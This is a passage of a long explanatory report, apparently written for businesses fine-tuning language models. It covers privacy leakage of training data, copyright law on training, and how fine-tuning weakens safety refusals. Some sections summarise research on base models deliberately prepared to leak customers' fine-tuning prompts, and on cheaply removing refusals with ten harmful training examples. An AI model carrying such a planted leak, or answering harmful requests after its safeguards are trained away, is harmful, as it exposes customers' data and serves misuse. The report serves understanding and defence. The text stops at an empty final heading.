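The test was demanding because part of the training taught the models to pick out personal details and print them. In the hospital records, Szep and colleagues found that how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers trained it far more aggressively. They suspect that a detail's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than raw frequency. If they are right, an order number that staff repeat in every reply is a bigger worry for the retailer than an address in an automatic footer.

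Extra passes over the training data also increase the risk, but a single pass creates it. Ilić and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, after each pass. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the refined membership test identified 54.1% of the training texts after the first pass and 90.2% after the third. A customer choosing between saved checkpoints should therefore consider the earliest one that produces good enough text.

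Larger models generally leak more of their training text. Furukawa and Oprea gave an attacker a short summary of each person's medical problem and allowed five guesses at the person's email address. Fine-tuning made no real difference with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, but it raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points at 7 billion weights and 13.8 points at 14 billion. The results of the hospital study are less clear. Larger base models produced more correct names even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number in models of 8 to 12 billion weights.

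### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Adapters leak much less than full fine-tuning in most comparisons. Ilić and colleagues trained three models both ways on the same news dataset. The refined membership test, again with 1% false alarms, caught these shares of the training passages:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
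| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the smallest model, 1.5% is barely better than guessing. But the protection weakens as models grow and also depends on the data. On a different news dataset, the same test identified 46.7% of the passages used to train an adapter for Llama 2.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 models for ten passes on scientific papers, generated 1,000 samples from each model and ran them through a plagiarism detector. When each training text appeared twenty times, the detector found paraphrased copying in more than half of the samples from the fully fine-tuned model. It found almost none in samples from models trained with adapters, whatever the model size or the amount of repetition.

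Wang and Li's result seems to contradict that of Noor and colleagues, who also used adapters and recovered half of the repeated phone numbers and addresses from some models. The results probably differ because Wang and Li let the models write freely, while Noor and colleagues supplied the exact words that preceded each secret. Noor and colleagues' adapters also covered the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers, which is closer to what Thinking Machines Lab recommends for good performance. Wang and Li's covered only the attention layers. An adapter makes accidental copying unlikely, but it is weaker protection against someone who already has half of an email and tries to extract the rest.

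### Details the base model learned earlier

Soon after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, *The Janus Interface* (2023) described how fine-tuning a model on a carefully designed dataset could recover personal information the model had apparently forgotten. The attack used some real personal records to help recover others.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, showed that an attacker does not need such records. They trained GPT-2 Medium on names and email addresses from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, then on unrelated text until it recalled only 42 of 100 target addresses. Further fine-tuning raised this to 63. In a stricter version, the new training data contained none of the target people or their addresses, and the model still recalled 57. A matching model that had never seen the targets got 13 right both before and after the same fine-tuning, so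 the extra addresses depended on what the first model had learned earlier.

Across six models, the gain ranged from 6 to 21 addresses per hundred. It shrank sharply when the researchers replaced the addresses with random strings unrelated to the names, and it almost disappeared when they had trained the model to suppress the targets. The danger is therefore greatest for details that follow a pattern, as work email addresses usually do.

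A customer can cause a similar effect by accident. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on encyclopedia text with email addresses inserted, each appearing once. Some addresses could not be extracted soon after the model had seen them, but could be once it had trained on other people's addresses. These made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses. The trigger was usually overlapping text, such as a shared first name. When the researchers removed such text and retrained the model, all but 10 of 177 addresses could no longer be extracted. The addresses came from earlier in the same fine-tuning run, but the researchers expect the same effect for data from the base model's original training.

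Borkar and colleagues also found that removing some people's details and retraining could expose other people's. If a former customer asks the retailer to erase her emails, retraining without them still protects her, but the retailer should repeat its leak tests on the new model because the old results may no longer hold for everyone else.

### A dishonest base-model developer

A dishonest base-model developer could recover much of a customer's training data, even though the developer never receives the file. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer can prepare an open-weight model before release so that it later reveals the prompts a customer fine-tunes it on. The developer only needs to be able to query the fine-tuned model. From a dataset of 5,000 examples, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts word for word,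 and 94.9% under ideal conditions. The prepared models scored as well as ordinary ones on general tests, so a customer would have little reason to suspect them.

The researchers tampered with these models themselves, so the result is not evidence that any developer has released a tampered model. But it gives a customer with valuable data a reason to care who built the base model, even if the customer trains on its own machines. An outside developer cannot query the custom model if only employees can reach it.

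Zhang and colleagues attribute the leak to computing the training loss on the customer's prompts as well as the answers, which several open-source tools do by default. Computing it only on the answers should weaken the attack considerably. Training for more passes does not reliably overwrite the developer's preparation and can make the leak worse.

### Customers who share one base model

A provider that serves many customers from one base model can keep each customer's data separate by training a different adapter for each. The retailer's emails affected only its own adapter, so no prompt to a competitor's model can reveal them, as long as the provider keeps the base weights frozen and loads the right adapter.

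The weak point is the software around the model. A server that handles hundreds of adapters has to pick one for every request, check that the sender may use it, and keep customers' uploaded files, logs and temporary results separate. A mistake in any of these steps could expose one customer's text to another, even if the model had memorised nothing. OpenAI had a failure of this general kind in March 2023, when a bug in a caching library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The experiments described above tested single models, not shared servers, so they provide no evidence of how often this happens to custom models.

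The separation disappears if the provider trains shared weights on customers' files. Every later custom model would then start from weights that may have memorised the retailer's emails, and work by Li and colleagues suggests that a competitor's fine-tuning could make some details from those emails easier to recover.

Separate adapters also don't protect people from each other when their data trains the same adapter. If a law firm trains a single model on all its clients' files, nothing in that setup keeps one client's information out of work for another. If two clients are in dispute, the firm would be safer with an adapter for each.

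### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

*M* is the randomized training procedure. *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would print a certain phone number. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit, with smaller values giving more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often around one in 100,000.

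Leaving δ aside, including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose that without a buyer's email, the chance of getting a model that prints her number is one in a million. Including the email could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 1, or about 3 in 1,000 at ε = 8. The real effect may be far smaller.

A person with ten emails in the dataset gets a much weaker guarantee than someone with one. Removing the emails one at a time can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε each time, or e^(10ε) in total. At ε = 1, that limit grows from 2.7 to about 22,000, and at ε = 8 it has 35 digits and guarantees nothing useful. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) therefore treats everything from one person as the unit to protect, so that a frequent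 correspondent gets the same guarantee as someone who wrote once. A customer whose provider offers "epsilon 8" should ask whether it applies to each record or each person.

The usual method caps how far each training example can push the weights, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the combined push. Noor and colleagues tested clipping with and without the noise. Without either change, planted values had to appear 10 times before half of them could be extracted from Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2. Clipping alone raised that threshold to 50 on Llama 3.2 and 20 on Gemma 2, but did not change it on Gemma 3. When they also added noise, at ε = 5, they extracted nothing from any of the four models, even values that had appeared 50 times. The formal bound for 50 copies would be e^250, which is too large to be meaningful, so this encouraging result is experimental and not mathematically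 guaranteed.

Membership inference is harder to stop. Marek and colleagues attacked Pythia 1B, a small research model, with a strong test that uses a second model trained on similar data. Without differential privacy, the test ranked training texts above unseen ones 98% to 100% of the time on average. This fell to 73% to 78% at ε = 8 and 61% to 64% at ε = 0.1. The figures at ε = 0.1 look too high, since that guarantee should limit any test to about 52.5%. Some of the apparent success probably comes from the second model or from differences between the two sets of texts. The simple comparison with the base model did little better than chance at either ε.

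### The cost in quality

The noise that hides individual records also hides some of what the customer wants the model to learn. Szep and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B with differentially private fine-tuning, at an ε of 6, on three tasks. The scores below are out of 100, but each task uses a different measure, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Examples | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy |
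|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting synthetic financial documents | About 30,000 | 12 | 87 | 75 |
| Extracting facts from pathology reports | 2,553 | 29 | 86 | 55 |
| Writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries | 26,306 | 52 | 71 | 70 |

The pathology reports, by far the smallest dataset, lost more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. Typical customers, who have hundreds or thousands of examples, are likely to have the same problem because the noise averages out less in a small dataset. The follow-up plans, the task most like drafting letters, lost very little. Stronger privacy lowered performance further, and at ε = 2 the score for financial documents fell to 66. Szep and colleagues also found that results from this kind of training varied a good deal between runs.

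### Removing names, removing duplicates and training at home

Taking personal details out of the dataset is the most direct protection, since a model can't memorise details it never saw. Furukawa and Oprea did this with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, which replaces each detail it finds with a label such as PERSON. General writing quality barely changed, but the model also learned to write the labels. In tasks that needed personal details, it left a label in the answer 36% of the time on medical conversations and 15% on legal ones. The retailer's letters could then begin "Dear PERSON". Replacing real names with invented ones might avoid this, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test it.

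The tool also left in nearly half of the place names and sometimes mistook a dose of medicine for a date of birth. Email addresses were easier to catch because they have a fixed form. A person should check a sample, particularly for unusual events that identify someone without naming them.

Removing duplicates takes little compute, and the results on repetition suggest that it helps most with text that appears ten times or more. Email archives contain a lot of such text because each reply quotes the messages before it. But deduplication only removes matching passages. If a buyer wrote ten different emails about one broken table, all ten would stay in the training data, with her name in each.

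A customer that trains on its own machines keeps the file away from the provider's staff, backups and subcontractors. The model still memorises the same text, and anyone who can query it can attempt the same attacks. The customer also needs suitable hardware and a base model whose weights it may download. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise for closed models in *PrivTune*. The customer runs the first layers on its own device and sends the provider only the output of those layers, with noise added. In a test on sorting film reviews, attempts to reconstruct the text succeeded about 10% of the time, and performance dropped by 3.33%. However, the test assumed that the provider did not know how the customer had made the noise, which seems optimistic if the provider also supplies the software.

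Once the retailer has trimmed and cleaned its dataset, differential privacy is worth trying if outsiders will use the model. A clinic with a few thousand records may find that it lowers the model's output quality too much. In that case, restricting who can query the model is probably the better protection.

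## When may copyrighted text be used to train a custom model?

A customer may train on copyrighted text if it owns the copyright, has the owner's permission, or can rely on an exception in the applicable law. Removing names and addresses helps protect privacy but does not remove the copyright, which protects the wording. Copyright covers nearly all modern writing, including business emails and product descriptions, and in most countries it arises without registration. It does not cover facts, ideas or an author's style.

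American judges have allowed training on copyrighted text without permission in some cases and ruled against it in others. Their decisions have depended mostly on how the developer got its copies and whether the finished tool competes with the works it was trained on. Competition is the harder issue for custom models, because customers usually choose training text that already does the job they want the model to do.

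### Four acts and three customers

Training a model on an article can involve several acts of copying, and a court can excuse some of them but not others. Copying the article into a dataset is clearly reproduction. Training makes more copies, many of them short-lived, in the memory of the provider's machines. If the finished weights hold the article in a form that someone can extract, the weights may themselves be a copy. The model may also produce text that repeats the article's protected wording.

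This question can arise when a publisher trains a model on its own archive, a marketing firm trains one on articles scraped from the web, or a user wants prose in the style of a living novelist.

| Act | Publisher | Marketing firm | Novelist's imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying into a dataset | Lawful for text it owns | Needs permission or an exception | Needs permission or an exception, even if the user bought the books |
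| Training | Lawful if its contracts with writers reach that far | Doubtful if the model writes rival articles | Contested, and weak in the United States |
| Storing in weights | Little risk for text it owns | May be a further copy | May be a further copy |
| Producing text | Free to repeat its own text | Infringes if protected passages come out | Style is free, but the novelist's sentences are not |

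The publisher is in the best position, but it may own the rights to less of its archive than it thinks. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that newspapers needed freelancers' permission before putting their printed articles into electronic databases. A 1995 contract that let a magazine print a review once is unlikely to cover training a language model. News agency reports, syndicated columns and extracts from books also belong to other people. The publisher should sort the archive by contract before training and leave out anything whose rights it can't trace.

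### Fair use in the United States

Fair use is a defence to copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use that serves a new purpose, which judges call transformative, does better.
2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than a list of facts.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was.
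4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled that training the Claude models on books was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But he did not excuse the company's library of pirated books, which held at least seven million copies from two illegal collections. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic had already won on training, so it paid for acquiring and keeping pirated copies, and the settlement binds no other court. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, therefore overstates the settlement's significance by calling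 it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the thirteen authors had not proved that Meta's Llama models harmed their sales. He accepted the theory of market dilution, that large numbers of machine-written novels can harm the market for the novels used in training even if the new ones don't copy a sentence. He wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". Future plaintiffs would have to show that the model can write such books, that these books sell in the same market as theirs, how many sales they displace, and how much of the damage depends on the developer being allowed to copy books for training. Two days earlier, Judge Alsup had rejected a similar argument, comparing it to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

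### The ROSS ruling and tools that compete with their source

The first federal appeals court to decide a case about training AI on copyrighted text ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that the writers had copied 2,243 headnotes so plainly that no reasonable juror could disagree.

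On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described the dispute for the court as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to become a direct competitor. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched.

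ROSS, whose product competed with Thomson Reuters's, lost even though its users never saw a headnote. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains that the trial judge rejected ROSS's defence that the headnotes only became numerical data behind the scenes. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, the judge decided the fair use factors on purpose and market effect for Thomson Reuters, and those on the nature of the work and the amount taken for ROSS.

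On appeal, ROSS's lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". ROSS relied on a decision from that April, which found that a website was probably entitled to republish building standards that had become law. The site copied the standards word for word, but its purpose was to tell people what the law is, and the standards body had not proved lost sales. ROSS was harder to defend on both purpose and lost sales. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that ROSS's lawyer conceded at the hearing that, "at some level", the two products were the same to a user.

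Opinions differ on how far the ruling reaches. The court noted that ROSS's system was not generative, since it only returned existing text, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost at once. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues instead that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection where an idea can be put in only a few ways. This objection is serious for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, but it would be much weaker for a novel or a magazine feature.

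Mills reads the ruling more broadly, as ending fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. Both California judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm because the argument is circular, since an owner could always say it would have sold a licence for the disputed use. The competition between ROSS and Westlaw is a safer guide to future cases than the existence of licences.

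A general model can write many kinds of text, so its developer can plausibly argue that it copied thrillers for a purpose far from entertaining thriller readers. That argument isn't available to someone who fine-tunes a model on thrillers to produce thrillers. The US Copyright Office similarly observed in a 2025 report that fine-tuning usually narrows a model and may bring it closer to the original purpose of the text. A narrow model can still serve a different purpose from the text it was trained on. For example, a model trained on news articles to sort customer complaints by topic doesn't compete with newspapers for readers.

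The marketing firm's case depends on what its model will write. If the firm scrapes garden tool reviews and trains a model to write more of them for its clients' sites, the output competes with the originals for readers and advertising. The usual argument that nobody could license so many works is also weak here. The developer of a base model copies millions of works, but a customer using 800 articles from six websites could email all six to ask for a license.

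### Can readers tell a novelist from a custom model?

Imitating a novelist raises Judge Chhabria's question about substitution directly, and there is now some evidence on it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers were asked to recreate.

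Readers compared one human passage with one machine passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though never of their own work, and 516 college graduates served as general readers. Together they made 10,920 comparisons. The study reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers pick the machine's passage with probability *p*, the odds ratio here is

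$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

because it divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the machine won 74% of comparisons, not 89%. In the table, the percentages for prompted models come from this formula.

| Readers and question | Prompted model: odds ratio (share won) | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio (share won) |
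|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts: better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict. The custom models won more than half of the comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The model's cost covers only the raw text, not the work of turning it into a novel.

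The study shows that a custom model imitates Salman Rushdie or Han Kang better than a talented graduate student does. It doesn't show that readers prefer the model's writing to the novelist's own, because the human passages were imitations too. It also used only one machine-written passage for each of the 30 authors. The readers didn't buy anything or see a name on a cover, which is often what sells a novel. Judge Chhabria guessed that machine-written books would hurt unknown authors most and famous ones little. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results count against him, since the models imitated very distinctive voices well. The results do weaken the idea that a distinctive voice is hard to copy, but because the test was blind, they don't show how loyal readers would be to an author they know by name.

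The researchers found no verbatim text from the books in the custom models' passages, and overlap with the originals was low. A provider can therefore argue that the output takes only style, which any human writer may do, and that a thousand people who write romances after reading Barbara Cartland compete with her without infringing. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this about the output but object to the copying done to train the model. Training on a novel requires copying it, which reading does not, so the copying needs its own legal justification. In their view, fair use should not justify copying an author's collected works to train a model to imitate that author.

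The paper's argument is strong on the purpose of the use but weaker on market harm, because the Copyright Office called market dilution "uncharted territory" and Judge Alsup rejected a similar theory. A minor result was that the models' success did not depend on how much text an author had published, so a customer could find it hard to explain in court why it needed every book.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a follow-up by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, calls the process "style extraction" and acknowledges that copyright law does not protect style as such. A novelist can currently bring a claim only over copying, and protection from imitation as such would require a new law. The paper also reports that many of the writers, on learning that they had preferred the machine's prose, began to value writing for its intention and process.

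### Europe's exception for text and data mining

European Union law has a specific exception for text and data mining, set out in the 2019 copyright directive, but no open-ended defence like fair use. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets anyone, including a for-profit company, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved the right. They may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires, so a customer should not keep a scraped dataset indefinitely.

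An owner reserves the right by opting out. For text on the open web, the directive calls for a machine-readable opt-out, such as an instruction to crawlers in a site's robots.txt file. It is less clear whether an ordinary sentence in the terms of use counts. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg decided that a photo agency's written ban was not a valid opt-out because software in 2021, when the copying took place, could not reliably interpret it. That reasoning is weaker for copying done now, since current language models can easily read terms of use. The marketing firm should treat a plain-language ban as an opt-out and keep a dated record of what each site said on the day it copied the articles.

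The opt-out for the novelist's books may be on the copyright page. In 2024, Penguin Random House began printing a notice there that reserves its titles from the text and data mining exception. Buying an ebook gives a user lawful access to it but does not override a valid reservation.

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers training a language model. The question reached it in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court's judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He still discusses them at length, treating the trained model separately from the copying that precedes it.

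Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar provisionally considers training generally covered by the exception, provided the developer does not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to, and Szpunar reserved the right to refine his views on training in later cases. He was also writing about general models. Under EU law, an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and a model trained on one living novelist's books to write similar ones would be much harder to reconcile with that condition.

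Replacing training with retrieval, where a model looks up articles as it answers, doesn't by itself avoid the problem. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), says that in Szpunar's view retrieval can infringe press publishers' rights in some circumstances. Under his approach, the marketing firm might be better off training on articles with no opt-out than fetching and rewording them live.

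The United Kingdom kept a narrower rule that covers text and data analysis only for non-commercial research. A British marketing firm that copies articles in Britain for a client's model therefore needs a licence or some other defence.

### Books that the base model already remembers

A model trained only on text the customer owns can still reproduce text owned by others. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. None of the books was in the fine-tuning data. They measured the share of each book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words, combining the results of many attempts.

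Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average was 7.4%, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the average across the three models was 48.5% for authors whose work was not used in the fine-tuning, and 35.2% for unseen books by authors whose other work was. The longest runs exceeded 460 words. When the researchers fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead, hardly any long passages appeared. This suggests that the models already contained the books and that certain kinds of fine-tuning led them to reproduce the text.

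The averages make the copying look more extensive than it usually was. For authors outside the fine-tuning data, about three-quarters of the matching words came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from runs longer than fifty. The models therefore reproduced roughly 3% of a typical book in long passages. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of more than fifty words. Popular books were reproduced most, which would be expected if their text appeared many times in the models' training data.

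The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, had a figure of 92% for one book without any fine-tuning by the researchers. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". OpenAI was right in the sense that nobody could open the weights and find a page of *Coraline*, but people call a compressed file a copy even though it doesn't contain readable pages either.

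Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, conclude that evidence of a model reproducing long passages could change the result on market harm, because the California judges ruled for the developers in cases where the authors had not shown that the models reproduced their books. They compare this with the Google Books litigation, where the court accepted Google's full scans partly because Google protected them well and showed readers only snippets. They also argue that if a model's weights contain copies, a developer can't avoid a strict country's law by training elsewhere, because distributing the model also distributes the copies.

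A developer can reasonably argue against market harm, since few people would fine-tune a model and sift through many attempts to read a ten-dollar novel. Judges may also hesitate to blame a developer for output that appears only after someone else has altered its model. The customer who altered it would have a harder time making this argument, especially if it sells the output. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for fiction should check long passages for matches with published books, including books by authors whose work was not in the fine-tuning data.

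### Do the weights contain a copy?

Courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers in the same month. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT would repeat in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich regional court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was reproduction under German law. It held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because the exception covers copies made to analyse a work, not a lasting copy inside the model. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users who asked for the lyrics, responsible for their appearance in the answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

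A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled largely against Getty Images, a picture agency that sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It then argued that the model itself was an infringing copy brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it did not store Getty's pictures. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

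The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. In Munich, the model had reproduced nine sets of lyrics nearly word for word, while the evidence in London was that the model had learned statistical patterns and stored no pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest that proof of stored copies might have changed the London result. That is plausible, although an appeal court could also read the statute differently.

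At the end of July 2026 the same Munich court went further, ruling for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the output itself. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail but is still a copy. They rejected American fair use after discussing it for some thirty pages. They also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

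Under the Munich court's reasoning, an adapter that can reproduce a scraped article would be a copy of that article, and so would each checkpoint and download. Deleting the dataset after training would not remedy the infringement. A German customer that downloads an open-weight base model may also be copying any books the model has memorized, even without fine-tuning it. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to such a small customer, and a rights holder would usually rather sue the developer.

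### Permission by contract

A licence avoids most of this uncertainty. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 per book to let a technology company train on their work for three years, and each author could refuse. The same year, the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells companies collective licences to articles and books, added some internal uses of AI to its main licence. A licence limited to internal use would not let the marketing firm write copy for clients.

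A customer buying a licence for fine-tuning should check that it covers details older licences leave out. The licence should allow the customer to send the text to a provider and say whether the customer may sell what the model writes. It should also say what happens to the adapter when the term ends, including whether the customer must stop using it, since nobody can remove one publisher's articles from trained weights.

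Owners' ability to bargain for such terms is disputed. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and objects that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with a company like Google. The objection applies less to a customer with a small budget, since a trade magazine can comfortably refuse a marketing firm. But refusing does little to help the magazine if it never learns that the firm trained on its articles.

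Website terms that forbid scraping or training bind people who have agreed to them. Agreement is easier to show when someone registered and ticked a box than when the site only linked to its terms at the foot of a page. In the EU, such a ban can override the mining exception for commercial users, because the directive protects research organisations' mining from contrary contracts but not mining under Article 4. In the United States, copyright law may override the ban. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a claim by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped public posts, partly because X was using its terms to try to control copying of posts that belonged to its users. A site that owns its articles would have a better claim. Breaking through a paywall can also be unlawful in itself. Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of interfering with a contract as well as infringing copyright.

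OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. This can affect a common shortcut, in which a customer asks a strong model for 2,000 sample letters and fine-tunes a cheaper open-weight model on them. Whether the resulting model counts as competing is arguable. A model that drafts letters about late sofa deliveries hardly competes with ChatGPT, but it does replace requests that the customer would otherwise have paid for. Some open-weight developers allow training on their models' output. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model does so expressly, and Meta has done so since Llama 3.1, on condition that the new model's name begins with "Llama".

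Authors see a double standard when developers defend training on other people's books but forbid training on their own models' answers. Developers can reply that their customers accepted the restriction in exchange for a service, whereas a fair-use claim concerns copying without any agreement. This reply is sound as contract law, but it won't persuade authors who were never asked for permission. Relying on contract also limits the developers' protection. American law generally gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote without enough human creative contribution, so a developer's ban binds the customer who agreed to it but usually not a stranger who finds the same text online.

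## Does fine-tuning weaken a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, even when the customer has every right to use the training text and the text contains nothing harmful. The customer can therefore end up with a model that is easier to misuse than the original. The size of the effect depends on the model, the kind of text and, to a worrying degree, chance.

Some safeguards are filters that run beside the model, and fine-tuning doesn't change them. Others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken these. The furniture retailer's emails contain no examples of such refusals, and the loss rewards only matching the staff's wording. Suppose a change to the weights makes a polite letter about a late sofa more probable, but also makes "I can't help with that" less probable after a request for a scam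 email. The loss still falls, because it is computed on the letter and not on the refusal.

The same weight matrices produce both refusals and ordinary answers, so training can't simply avoid the weights used for refusals. Using an adapter doesn't solve this, because an adapter can change refusals as easily as other answers, but removing it restores the model's original behaviour.

### The 2023 experiments

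Soon after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade.

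Deliberately removing GPT-3.5's safeguards cost less than $0.20. Training it on ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the effect extended beyond the examples the models were trained on. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, suggests that the training exposed harmful behaviour the safeguards had been suppressing, rather than adding new harmful behaviour.

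Fine-tuning also weakened safeguards when the customer had no harmful intent, though to a lesser degree. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Refusals of requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more consistently than refusals in other categories.

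### Ordinary data and newer models

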